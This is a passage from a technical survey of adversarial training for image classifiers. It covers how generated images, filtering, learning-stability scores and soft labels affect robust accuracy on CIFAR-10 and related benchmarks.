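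WRN-28-10, a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and 36 million parameters, reached 54.44% robust accuracy without extra data and 55.37% when Gaussian images made up 20% of each batch. Shares from 10% to 50% all improved robustness, while larger shares reduced it. Ten runs without extra data varied by about 0.39 points either way, so the 0.93-point gain is probably real, though picking the best of several mixes may exaggerate it slightly.

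The Gaussians preserve little more than the average image of each class and how pixels vary together within that class. The same kind of information mattered in the regression example, and it is enough for a small gain in a real network.

### Conditions for a gain

Gowal and colleagues also worked out when training on generated images would be as good as training on the true distribution. The classifier that assigns the pseudo-labels must be right on every realistic image. The other requirements depend on the capacity of the robust network:

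- If its capacity is limited, the generator must match the true distribution exactly, because the network would otherwise spend capacity on unrealistic images.
- If its capacity is unlimited, the network can fit every image, so the generator only has to produce every kind of realistic image with some probability, however small. It must also never produce an image that lies within the perturbation budget of a realistic one but has a different pseudo-label, because no network could satisfy both labels.

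These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and no real system meets them, but they suggest that larger networks should tolerate poor generators better. To test this, the researchers treated images from the BigGAN generator as the real data. They trained networks on 99% Gaussian images and 1% BigGAN images from all ten classes, then tested them on new BigGAN images. The largest network, WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters, beat the smallest, a ResNet-18, by 17.37 points.

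They also tested worse labels. With a million images from a good generator, WRN-28-10 reached 60.73% robust accuracy. When a classifier with only 74.47% accuracy assigned the pseudo-labels, robust accuracy fell to 58.15%, so the gain was about two fifths smaller.

### How much weight generated images should get

Xing and colleagues split a robust model's remaining error into error from wrong pseudo-labels, error from unrealistic images, and an interaction between the two. Their theory covers linear and logistic regression when there are many examples.

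The label cost explains why pseudo-labels help more under attack. In ordinary training, a model trained on unlimited pseudo-labeled data simply reproduces the classifier that labeled it, mistakes included. Under attack, the squared loss becomes

$$\big((x+a)^\top\theta-x^\top\theta_0-\text{noise}\big)^2$$

where $a$ is the perturbation. The attack multiplies the learned weights $\theta$ but not the weights $\theta_0$ behind the labels, so the loss is more sensitive to errors in $\theta$ than to errors in the labels. As the budget grows, the label cost becomes small relative to the error of training on the labeled data alone.

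The generator cost involves a trade-off. Suppose there are $n_1$ real and $n_2$ generated images, and the generated ones have a share $g$ of the total weight. In simplified form, the cost is proportional to

$$g^2b^2+(1-g)^2\frac{v}{n_1}+g^2\frac{v}{n_2}$$

where $b$ measures how far the generator is from the real distribution and $v$ measures how much individual images vary. With real images alone, the cost is $v/n_1$. Take a mediocre generator for which $b^2$ happens to equal this amount:

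| Generated images | Their share of the weight | Cost, relative to real images alone |
|---|---|---|
| as many as real ones | 50% | 75% |
| unlimited | 50% | 50% |
| unlimited | 100% | 100% |

A mediocre generator can therefore halve this part of the error, but the benefit disappears if its images take too large a share from the real ones. For a fixed share $g$, a larger $n_2$ only shrinks the last term, which is why Xing and colleagues could prove that more generated images always help if the weight is right. In this model, discarding images helps only if the remaining ones are closer to the real distribution.

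They also propose an algorithm that sets the weight during the first fifth of training by comparing the losses on real and generated images. They tested it on a network that tells airplanes from cars, with 1,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images. The extra images were real photographs, half of them from the other eight classes to imitate a poor generator. With equal weights, robust accuracy was 76.1% with 2,000 extra images, lower than the 78.5% with 200. With 2,000 extra images, the algorithm reached 79.4%, and the best fixed weight, which took many training runs to find, reached 79.6%.

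### Four generators compared

Gowal and colleagues compared four generators trained only on CIFAR-10. VDVAE, a variational autoencoder, decodes images from random codes. BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are generative adversarial networks, which are trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. DDPM is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. For each generator, the table shows the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 trained on a million generated images, mixed with real ones in the proportion that worked best.

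| Generator | FID | Nearest neighbour is another generated image | Coverage of test set | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | – | 54.44% |
| Gaussians | 117.62 | 99.65% | 12.24% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 75.89% | 33.76% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 70.22% | 39.06% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 44.65% | 48.29% | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 41.54% | 49.10% | 60.73% |

The two middle columns compare 10,000 images each from the generator, the training set and the test set, using Inception network features. If the generated images were indistinguishable from real ones, about a third of them would have another generated image as their nearest neighbour. Coverage is the share of test images that are the closest test image to at least one generated image. The real training images cover 52.27% of the test set, so DDPM's coverage is close to the realistic maximum.

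The same measurements help explain why augmentation was a poor substitute for new images. With mixup, which blends pairs of training images, 90% of the results were closest to a training image and only 4% to a test image. Of the DDPM images, 29% were closest to a training image and 29% to a test image.

Training on images from a poor generator can also make a classifier much less robust on real images than on generated ones. Networks trained only on BigGAN images had 43.34% robust accuracy on real test images and about 52 points more on new BigGAN images. Networks trained only on DDPM images reached 58.43% on real images, more than networks trained on the 50,000 real training images.

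### From generator to training batch

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Train a generator on the labeled set, or choose an existing one.
2. Draw the images and store them before adversarial training begins. If a filter will follow, draw several times as many as needed.
3. Label them. A class-conditional generator takes a class as input, so the requested class serves as the label. Images from an unconditional generator need pseudo-labels from a classifier.
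4. If filtering, score every image with an ordinary classifier and keep the same number of top-scoring images for each class.
5. Mix real and generated images in a fixed proportion in every batch.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, followed this procedure with EDM, a newer diffusion model. Real images made up 30% of each batch when they had a million generated images, and 20% when they had more. Each epoch had 50,000 images, so a larger pool of generated images did not lengthen training. Over 400 epochs with a million generated images, the network trained on each real image about 120 times and on each generated one about 14 times.

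The main papers differ in whether they filter:

| Work and generator | Images drawn | Images kept | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues: VDVAE, BigGAN | 5 million each | 1 million each | classifier score, top 100,000 per class |
| Gowal and colleagues: StyleGAN2, DDPM | until each class had 100,000 | 1 million each | none |
| Wang and colleagues: EDM, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 5 million | 1 million | classifier score, top 20% per class |
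| Wang and colleagues: EDM, pools above 1 million, and all pools for SVHN and TinyImageNet | 1 to 50 million | all | none |
| *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*: several diffusion-type models | up to 300 million | all | none described |

Samples from two of the four generators in the 2021 comparison were filtered, and those two generators still ranked lowest. StyleGAN2 and DDPM can be compared more directly because neither set was filtered.

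### Results from 2021 to 2024

In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) combined generated images with augmentation and weight averaging, which uses a running average of the network's parameters. They later split the work into two papers, one of which is *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*. The table lists the best CIFAR-10 results obtained without outside images at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

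| Work | Generated images | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* (2020) | none | WRN-70-16 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) | 1 million, DDPM | WRN-70-16 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| Gowal and colleagues (2021) | 100 million, DDPM | WRN-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues (2023) | 50 million, EDM | WRN-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
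| *Adversarial Robustness Limits* (2024) | 300 million different images | WRN-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best model in Bunzel's *VanillaBench*, with 75.28%, is only 1.6 points above the 2024 record.

A better generator can greatly reduce the number of images needed. WRN-28-10 reached 63.35% robust accuracy with 1 million EDM images, almost the same as the 63.38% it reached with 100 million DDPM images. The EDM images also had the advantages of being filtered and of getting their labels from the generator's class input.

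Wang and colleagues also varied the number of images while keeping the length of training at 400 epochs:

| Generated images | Robust accuracy at best epoch | At end of training |
|---|---|---|
| none | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting had disappeared by 500,000 images, and gains beyond a million were small. But these runs could use only about 14 million generated images in total, so most of the 50 million went unused. Training longer with generated images helped much more. With 20 million of them and larger batches, going from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%. But going from 400 to 800 epochs without generated images lowered the best-epoch result from 54.57% to 53.13%.

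*Adversarial Robustness Limits* turned such observations into scaling laws, formulas that predict the loss from the size of the network and the amount and quality of the data. Its authors trained eight Wide ResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million images from seven generator settings. Nearly every image appeared only once. One of their formulas can be written as

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}}+E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

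where $L$ is the TRADES loss under attack, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of images. The other letters are constants fitted to the runs. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second. Neither affects the third, so in this model no number of images makes up for a poor generator.

According to the formulas, the network of Wang and colleagues was too large for its computing budget. A network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, trained on more images with no more computation, reached 71.59% robust accuracy. Another network reached 71.7% after training only on generated images, though the generator had learned from real ones. The formulas also predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching that level with 2024 methods would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics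 processors of that time.

The gains extend to other datasets but vary in size. On CIFAR-100, the best robust accuracy without outside images rose from 30.03% in 2020 to 42.67% in 2023. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the generator's training data mattered most. A million images from an EDM trained only on TinyImageNet raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. The same number from an EDM trained on ImageNet, which includes TinyImageNet and much more data from outside it, raised robust accuracy to 31.30%.

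In 2021, Gowal and colleagues gained little from generated images on ImageNet itself. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, five million DDPM images raised the robust accuracy of a 152-layer ResNet from 44.44% to 45.30%. A 50-layer ResNet gained only 0.18 points, which fits the prediction that small networks benefit less from imperfect images.

Diffusion models can also help without supplying more images. Huang and colleagues trained classifiers to align their internal features with a diffusion model's, which consistently improved adversarial training across datasets and settings.

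### Does a lower FID predict higher robustness?

Within one generator, a lower FID goes with higher robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues varied the number of denoising steps in EDM. Five steps gave an FID of 35.54 and robust accuracy of 57.78%, ten gave 2.48 and 62.81%, and twenty gave 1.82 and 63.35%. More than twenty steps made both slightly worse. The differences among the best settings are small, given that repeated runs vary by about 0.12 points, but the overall trend is clear.

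FID is much less reliable for comparing different generators. Sehwag and colleagues had already found that it misranked seven generators. In the 2021 comparison, StyleGAN2 had a better FID than DDPM, but training on its images gave 2.56 points less robust accuracy. FID also doesn't measure label accuracy. Class-conditional EDM images gave higher robust accuracy than unconditional ones (62.81% against 62.45%) despite their worse FID (2.48 against 1.96), probably because the class used to generate an image is a more accurate label than a classifier's prediction.

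FID doesn't penalize copying either, so a generator that memorized the training set would have an almost perfect FID and add nothing new to the training data. Coverage of the test set correctly ranked all five image sources in the 2021 comparison, including StyleGAN2 and DDPM. Five sources are too few to establish a rule. Anyone who uses coverage to choose a generator should compute it on held-out images, not on the final test set.

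The scaling law with the FID terms accurately predicted the loss for two generator settings that weren't used to fit it. One was PFGM++, a different type of model from EDM, but its FID of 1.76 was very close to EDM's best, so this was an easy test. The formula also fitted poorly when the worst images, with an FID of 35.54, were included.

### What filtering can remove

An ordinary classifier tends to be most confident about typical images of a class, so a strict filter reduces the variety of the images kept. If the images followed a one-dimensional normal distribution, keeping the fifth nearest the mean would remove 98% of the variance. With 100 independent dimensions, keeping the nearest fifth would remove about 19% of the variance in each. Classifier confidence is not the same as distance from the average image, so the actual loss could be larger or smaller.

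Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found this bias in ordinary training in *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting*. They split each class's real images into two groups of roughly equal size. An image is "homogeneous" if it is the nearest neighbour of at least one other image in its class, and "heterogeneous" otherwise. Generated images resembled the homogeneous group more, so typical images were already overrepresented before any filtering. Selecting the images that CLIP matched best to their class name also favoured the homogeneous group.

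Filtering with CLIP did worse than random selection. In one experiment, a network trained on ImageNet alone had 64.22% clean accuracy. Adding three million extra images raised this to 73.54% when they were chosen at random, but only to 70.88% when they were chosen by CLIP. Choosing them by Liu and colleagues' score, which is higher for images that resemble real ones and lower for images that resemble the most typical ones, gave 74.02%. The best balance between these two criteria depended on the generator. For StyleGAN2, the weakest of the three they tested, resemblance to real images was nearly all that mattered. Variety became more important with better generators and larger selections.

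The filter's training data also matters. Du, Zhao and Li (2026), in *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection*, studied ordinary training on tasks whose test images come from a different distribution than the training images. Average accuracy was 68.26% without selection. It fell to 62.87% when a classifier trained on the training images filtered the data, but rose to 70.86% when the classifier was trained on validation images that resembled the test images. Such a large loss is less likely on CIFAR-10, where the training and test images come from the same distribution, but it is a real risk for a robust classifier meant for different conditions.

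Selecting generated data repeatedly is more dangerous than selecting it once. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) studied generators trained on the selected output of earlier generators, rather than adversarial training. They proved for Gaussian data that if every round selects the samples closest to a fixed target, the variance shrinks to zero, even if the training set keeps all earlier data. They also tested selection on CIFAR-10, using reference sets with very uneven class proportions. After ten rounds, the covariance matching of Rezaei and colleagues gave a worse FID than random selection (115 against 106). Adversarial training usually draws from a generator only once, so it avoids the repeated shrinkage, but a biased reference set can still distort a single selection.

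There is less evidence from adversarial training, and it is mixed. Sehwag's group reported a further gain from selecting generated images by their "synthetic scores". Gowal and colleagues' filter improved the FID of VDVAE's images from 36.88 to 26.44 but worsened that of BigGAN's from 11.07 to 13.78. Filtering may therefore help with images from a weak generator but harm those from a somewhat better one, though Gowal and colleagues did not report robust accuracy for the unfiltered images.

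Wang and colleagues' results suggest that it is better to keep all the images when the generator is good. Training on the top million of five million EDM images gave 63.35% robust accuracy, while training on an unfiltered set of five million for the same number of epochs gave 64.05%. The two sets differ in size as well as filtering, so a random million might have done worse than the filtered million. But someone who already has five million images and a fixed training budget must choose between filtering them and keeping them all, and filtering gave lower accuracy here.

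## Scoring examples by how stably they are learned

Learning stability is the share of training epochs in which a network correctly classifies an example under attack. Unlike confidence, which comes from a finished classifier, this score uses the history of a whole adversarial training run. On three labeled datasets, researchers could remove the least stable 40% to 60% of training images and lose less than one percentage point of robust accuracy. Ordinary training benefits from these images, but adversarial training can do without them, probably because an attack can change what an ambiguous image shows while its label stays the same.

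The score is harder to use on extra data because candidates have neither human labels nor a training history. A candidate with a wrong pseudo-label can also look stable if the labeler makes the same mistake on many similar images.

### Three scores from the training history

*Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* defines the learning stability of an image $x$ with label $y$ as

$$s(x)=\frac1T\,\Big|\big\{t\in\{1,\dots,T\}:\ f_t(x+\delta_t)=y\big\}\Big|$$

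where $T$ is the number of epochs, $f_t$ the network at epoch $t$ and $\delta_t$ the perturbation that the attack finds for it. Adversarial training attacks every image anyway, so recording the results adds almost no work to a run.

The values themselves depend on the length of the run, because a network that trains for long enough eventually fits nearly every image. The order of the images is much steadier. It stayed similar across random starting weights, numbers of epochs, three training methods and three network architectures. The researchers therefore work with ranks:

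1. Adversarially train a ResNet-18 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for 160 epochs, with a ten-step PGD attack.
2. Rank the images by learning stability.
3. Repeat the run ten times and average the ten ranks of each image.

This gives only about 1,600 different values for 50,000 images, so many images tie. The ranking is precise enough to sort the dataset into ten groups, but not to compare two images of similar stability.

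Two related scores use the same kind of record. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) counts forgetting events in ordinary training, which occur when the network misclassifies an example that it got right the last time it came up. An example is "unforgettable" if the network learns it and never gets it wrong again. The other score, learning order, is the epoch in which the network first gets the example right.

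Here is how the three scores treat some possible histories, where 1 stands for an epoch with a correct prediction and 0 for one with a wrong prediction:

| Ten epochs | Learning stability | Forgetting events | First learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0011111111 | 0.8 | 0 | epoch 3 |
| 1010111111 | 0.8 | 2 | epoch 1 |
| 1111111100 | 0.8 | 1 | epoch 1 |
| 0000000011 | 0.2 | 0 | epoch 9 |
| 0000000000 | 0 | 0, but ranked as infinitely many | never |

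The histories 0011111111 and 1010111111 have the same stability. The example with history 0011111111 is the easier of the two by forgetting events but the harder by learning order. The history 0000000011 counts as unforgettable, although the network was wrong for eight of the ten epochs. Toneva and colleagues rank examples that the network never learns as if they were forgotten infinitely often, because they would otherwise look as easy as the unforgettable ones.

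If $t_1$ is the epoch in which the network first gets an example right and $w$ is the number of later epochs in which it gets the example wrong, then

$$s=1-\frac{(t_1-1)+w}{T}$$

Late learning and forgetting therefore both lower an example's stability score. Unlike a count of forgetting events, the score also reflects how long the example stays forgotten.

The three scores partly agree but are not interchangeable. Toneva and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.56 between the number of forgetting events and the time of first learning. Forgetting counts from two runs with different random seeds had a correlation of 0.89. In adversarial training, unstable examples also tend to be learned late. However, learning order varies more between training set-ups than stability does, so *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* prefers stability.

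### Removing the least stable examples

To find out whether unstable examples are useful, the researchers removed growing shares of the training set, either at random or starting with the least stable images, and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on the rest. Random removal controls for the effect of having less training data. They measured robust accuracy at the best epoch of each run, using AutoAttack at 8/255.

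With plain adversarial training, the researchers could remove up to 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 and 50% of TinyImageNet for a loss of less than one point. Random removal lowered robust accuracy quickly. The exact figures for CIFAR-10 without its least stable 20% are:

| Training method and budget | Clean accuracy, all images | Clean accuracy, 20% removed | Robust accuracy, all images | Robust accuracy, 20% removed |
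|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 8/255 | 83.92% | 82.26% | 48.12% | 48.24% |
| Plain, 12/255 | 76.08% | 77.85% | 48.95% | 49.22% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 81.73% | 78.16% | 48.18% | 49.35% |
| TRADES, 12/255 | 76.56% | 73.53% | 45.40% | 46.85% |

The budgets in the table apply to training, and the test attack stayed at 8/255. Under plain adversarial training, the gains in robust accuracy are no larger than the usual variation between repeated runs. The gains under TRADES are larger, but clean accuracy fell by 3.0 to 3.6 points. Raising $\beta$ also trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy, so the TRADES gains don't prove that the removed images were harmful.

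It is safer to conclude that the least stable fifth of CIFAR-10 adds almost nothing to the robust accuracy of this small network, though removing the same images can make a very large network somewhat less robust. Removal also lowers clean accuracy, so *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* presents it as a way to study the data and advises against using it as a training method.

Removing unstable images also reduced robust overfitting, which is unusual because overfitting normally gets worse as the training set shrinks. On CIFAR-10, the drop in robust accuracy late in training disappeared once about 30% of the images were removed under plain adversarial training, or about 50% under TRADES. When images were removed at random, the drop was still prominent at most training set sizes.

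Large amounts of extra data also prevent robust overfitting, so removing unstable candidates from a large pool is unlikely to reduce it much further.

The choice of test attack can change which training set looks better. In five repeated runs, the full CIFAR-10 training set looked about two points better than the set without its least stable 20% when the test attack was PGD, even with 1,000 steps. The advantage was no longer clear under Square Attack or RayS, which uses only the predicted class, and under AutoAttack the full set could do worse. The researchers suspect that unstable images lie so close to the decision boundary that they distort the loss around it, making it harder for PGD to find good perturbations.

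### Ordinary training needs the unstable examples

The researchers also split CIFAR-10 into a stable and an unstable half with equal numbers of images per class. Adversarial training on the stable half gave much higher robust accuracy than training on the unstable half, with almost no robust overfitting. With ordinary training, the unstable half gave higher clean accuracy.

Toneva and colleagues had already found that ordinary training does not need the easy examples. About 31% of the CIFAR-10 training images were unforgettable in all five of their runs. Removing the least forgotten 30% of the dataset did not noticeably lower test accuracy, and removing 35% lowered it by less than 0.2 points. They also removed blocks of 5,000 images at a time, and accuracy mostly fell further when the images in the block were forgotten more often. They compare these frequently forgotten images to support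 vectors, the few training points that determine the boundary of a classic type of linear classifier.

The trend reversed for the most forgotten images, some of which seemed to do harm. Toneva and colleagues suggest that these may be outliers or mislabeled. In a separate test, they gave 20% of the images random wrong labels. These images became the most forgotten in the dataset, and none was unforgettable.

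Wrong labels are not the main reason for low stability in CIFAR-10, however. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* calls unstable examples "low-quality", but the researchers inspected samples and found that many were ambiguous rather than mislabeled. They also cite studies that put the share of label errors in such benchmarks far below 40%, the share of images that the researchers could remove.

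An ambiguous image can help an ordinary classifier place the boundary between two classes. Adversarial training also requires the classifier to give the same answer everywhere within the perturbation budget, and an image near the boundary may be closer to it than the size of that budget.

### How an attack can make a correct label wrong

A second paper by the same three researchers, *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021), offers an explanation. Suppose 70 out of 100 people would call a blurry image a truck and 30 would call it a car. The attack adds features that make "truck" less likely, and perhaps only 50 people would still call it a truck. The training program keeps the old label anyway and trains the network to answer "truck" with full confidence.

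If the attack lowers the true probability of the assigned label from 100% to 90% for every image, about 10% of the labels in the perturbed training set are effectively wrong, even though no single image looks badly mislabeled. The small human test on perturbed CIFAR-10 images suggests a similar share of wrong labels.

Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the share of wrong labels $p_e$. In the ideal case, where the attacker knows the true label probabilities, it is

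$$p_e\;\ge\;\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L}\;-\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M\;-\;\text{sampling error}$$

Here $q$ is the average true probability of the assigned labels, so it equals 1 if no image is ambiguous. $L$ limits how fast the true probabilities change around an image, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are the smallest and largest curvature. The first term grows with the perturbation budget and the ambiguity of the images. The second grows with the square of the budget, so the bound is only informative for small budgets. The constants also describe true probabilities, which are unknown for photographs, so the theorem supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

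Experiments give better support. Dong and colleagues perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using a robust network, and then trained another network on them without any further attack. The new network clearly overfitted with perturbations of up to 16/255, but not on the unperturbed images or on images with Gaussian noise as large as 80/255. The overfitting therefore requires neither a continuing attack nor robust test accuracy, and input noise alone does not cause it. It appears when the perturbations push images towards other classes while the labels stay fixed.

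*Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* links this effect to unstable images in an experiment. The researchers trained the best network from an adversarial training run for another 30 epochs, using attacks that mostly pushed images towards the class "airplane". Its robust accuracy on airplanes fell markedly, while the other classes were much less affected. Training on stable images alone made little difference. The researchers suggest that the attack adds real airplane features to an ambiguous picture of, say, a ship. The network is then trained to label the picture "ship", so it learns to ignore features that it needs to recognise airplanes.

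If labels are the problem, better labels should work as well as removal or better. Dong and colleagues replaced each label with a mixture of two parts:

$$y_{\text{new}}=\lambda\,\mathrm{softmax}(z/\tau)+(1-\lambda)\,y$$

where $z$ are the logits that an already trained robust network gives to the perturbed image, and $\tau$ is a temperature that flattens the probabilities when it is above 1. They chose both settings on validation images, which gave $\lambda=0.8$ and $\tau=1.47$ for CIFAR-10.

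A ResNet-18 trained with the usual labels had 47.35% robust accuracy against AutoAttack at its best epoch and 41.42% at its last. With the new labels, it had 49.05% and 48.80%, so the drop from best to last epoch shrank from 5.93 points to 0.25. On CIFAR-100, the drop shrank from 5.04 points to 0.12.

Clean accuracy at the best epoch rose from 82.67% to 84.26%, whereas removing the least stable 20% had lowered it under the same training method and budget. This suggests that ambiguous images contain useful information when their labels express the ambiguity. It also helps explain why label smoothing did not help Gowal and colleagues, since smoothing softens every label by the same amount, whether or not the image is ambiguous.

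The relabeling result is not conclusive evidence for the label-noise explanation. Training on another network's probabilities, called distillation, may help for reasons unrelated to label noise. A small network may also be unable to fit the hardest images under attack, whatever their labels are. Label noise and limited network capacity could both contribute.

### Stability against a pseudo-label

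The formula for learning stability contains the true label $y$, which a candidate doesn't have. Cho, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling*, show how to compute scores of this kind without it, although they study ordinary training:

1. Get human labels for a random 10% of the dataset.
2. Train a labeler on these and the unlabeled images with FixMatch, a method that uses the labeler's confident predictions as training targets.
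3. Give every unlabeled image the label that the labeler finds most likely.
4. Train a separate network from scratch on the whole dataset and record its predictions in every epoch.
5. Score each image by how well these predictions match its label or pseudo-label.

Step 4 uses a new network because the labeler agrees with its own pseudo-labels by construction. One of the scores is the average margin over the run, with $\hat y$ for the pseudo-label and $p_t$ for the network's probabilities at epoch $t$:

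$$\mathrm{AUM}(x)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(p_t(\hat y\mid x)-\max_{c\ne\hat y}p_t(c\mid x)\Big)$$

AUM is closely related to learning stability. The network's prediction matches the pseudo-label exactly when the margin is positive, so stability counts the epochs with a positive margin, while AUM also measures how large the margin is. Adapting the procedure to adversarial training requires making step 4 an adversarial training run and computing the score from predictions on perturbed images.

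The accuracy of the pseudo-labels varies greatly between datasets. Cho and colleagues report that 95.4% were correct on CIFAR-10, 74.1% on CIFAR-100 and 61.7% on Food-101, a collection of photographs of dishes. More than a third of the scores on Food-101 therefore measure agreement with a wrong label.

Wrong pseudo-labels are less of a problem in Cho and colleagues' method than in choosing extra data for adversarial training. Cho and colleagues use pseudo-labels only to decide which images to keep, and people then label those images before the final training. In robust self-training, the model also trains on the pseudo-labels of the selected images, including any wrong ones.

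Stability can expose wrong pseudo-labels if the errors have no pattern. A random wrong label contradicts what the network learns from similar images, which is why the mislabeled images in Toneva and colleagues' experiments were forgotten so often. But a labeler's mistakes usually follow a pattern, which the new network can learn. If the labeler labels every teapot as a truck, the network may also classify teapots as trucks, even under attack, in nearly every epoch. Selecting the most stable candidates would then favour these mislabeled images.

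The labeled images protect against only some of these mistakes. If the labeler calls a certain type of cat a dog, labeled cats of the same type contradict it during training, which should lower the stability of the mislabeled candidates. But CIFAR-10 has no teapots, so no labeled image contradicts the rule about teapots. Learning stability therefore can't replace a relevance filter. Tuning the cut-off on pseudo-labeled validation images, as Cho and colleagues do, doesn't reveal such mistakes either, because the validation labels contain them too.

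Low stability is also hard to interpret. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* points out that neither learning order nor the number of times a prediction flips can distinguish mislabeled examples from rare or complex ones. The paper proposes training the network on one part of the data, continuing on another part, and scoring each example from the first part by how long the network takes to forget it. The network forgets mislabeled examples quickly and rare ones comparatively slowly.

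For extra data, the second part should consist of human-labeled images. If it came from the same pool as the first, it would repeat the labeler's mistakes, so training on it would not push the network to forget them. Even human-labeled CIFAR-10 images might not make the network forget a rule about teapots, since teapots are not a CIFAR-10 class.

### Predicting scores for a large pool

A candidate must also be used in training to get a score, so scoring a whole pool directly means adversarially training on all of it first. The scores from a single run may still be imprecise. If the run uses each candidate 20 times, for example, learning stability can take only 21 different values.

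*Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation* (Nieth, Altstidl and colleagues, 2024) scores a small part of the pool and predicts the scores of the rest. The score, called dynamic uncertainty, is the standard deviation of the probability of an image's label over a window of ten epochs, averaged over all such windows. Images that the network always gets right and images that it always gets wrong can both score near zero, so the score is not simply the opposite of learning stability. The method keeps the images with the highest scores. Its results are useful here mainly because they show how well scores from the training history can be predicted.

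They first tested whether the score has to come from predictions under attack. They removed 25% of the CIFAR-10 training images and adversarially trained a network on the rest. Robust accuracy was 54.2% with the full dataset and 47.6% after random removal. When scores guided the removal, it was 50.2% with scores from ordinary training, 50.1% with scores from an adversarially trained network's clean predictions, and 52.6% with scores from its predictions under attack. When half of the dataset had to be removed, the scores from ordinary training and from predictions under attack agreed on only about two thirds of the images, compared with half by chance.

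To predict scores, Nieth and colleagues trained on 100,000 generated images and computed their dynamic uncertainty, then did the same for the original CIFAR-10 images. They gave each remaining candidate the average score of its nearest neighbours among these images, measured in the features of a network built to detect copied pictures. In this way they selected one million of two million generated images:

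| Choice of one million images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.13% |
| Highest predicted scores overall | 62.29% |
| Highest predicted scores within each class | 63.56% |

Class-balanced selection beat random selection by 0.43 points, a small gain but larger than the variation Wang and colleagues saw between repeated runs. Selecting by the same scores without balancing the classes did worse than random selection. The random million also came within 0.22 points of the million that Wang and colleagues had filtered by classifier score, so neither kind of selection made much difference with this generator.

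Prediction loses much of the information in the scores. On a separate set of 50,000 generated images, which gave 53.32% robust accuracy in full, Nieth and colleagues could compare predicted scores with directly computed ones:

| Share removed | Computed scores | Predicted scores | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.26% | 50.39% | 47.95% |
| 50% | 48.52% | 42.11% | 45.37% |

At 25%, the predicted scores kept a little over half of the advantage over random removal. At 50%, removal by predicted score was more than three points worse than random removal, and clean accuracy dropped to 67.1%, compared with 78.2% for random removal. An uneven mix of classes may be part of the reason, since class balance mattered so much in the larger experiment.

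Schmidt, Dhungel and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation*, report the 25% figures again, along with a correlation of 0.54 between predicted and computed scores. This is not independent confirmation, because Nieth is an author of both papers. They also tried the method without human labels, using pseudo-labels from a simple classifier on top of a pretrained image network. Scores predicted from a fifth of CIFAR-10 had a correlation of up to 0.55 with the scores computed on all of it, but they did not test whether training on the selected images helped.

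Averaging over neighbours pulls every prediction towards the middle, so the most extreme scores disappear. On ImageNet, Schmidt, Dhungel and colleagues found the largest errors on images with unusual backgrounds, several objects or poor visual quality, and the smallest on typical, centred pictures. Predicted scores are therefore least reliable for ambiguous candidates.

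## Which end of the ranking to keep

Researchers disagree about which candidates to keep after ranking them. Some keep images that a classifier labels confidently or learns stably, while others keep images near the decision boundary, where a small change can flip the prediction. They disagree partly because they start with different pools. Keeping confident images works on a raw corpus of mostly irrelevant images, while keeping boundary images works on a pool that is already clean, provided that a good share of the selection is random. On a clean pool, neither approach has clearly beaten long training on all the images, so selection there mainly reduces computation.

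### The case for each end

*Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) defines the two rules for ordinary training of a linear classifier with weights $w$. The "keep hard" rule keeps an example $x$ if $|w^\top x|\le\xi$, so that it lies within a chosen distance of the boundary. The "keep easy" rule keeps it if $|w^\top x|>\xi$. A third rule, from earlier work, covers everything in between by keeping examples with a probability proportional to

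$$\big(p\,(1-p)\big)^{\omega}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to one of two classes. Setting $\omega=0$ selects at random. With $\omega=1$, the rule is 25 times as likely to keep an example with $p=0.5$ as one with $p=0.99$, and with $\omega=-1$ it is 25 times less likely.

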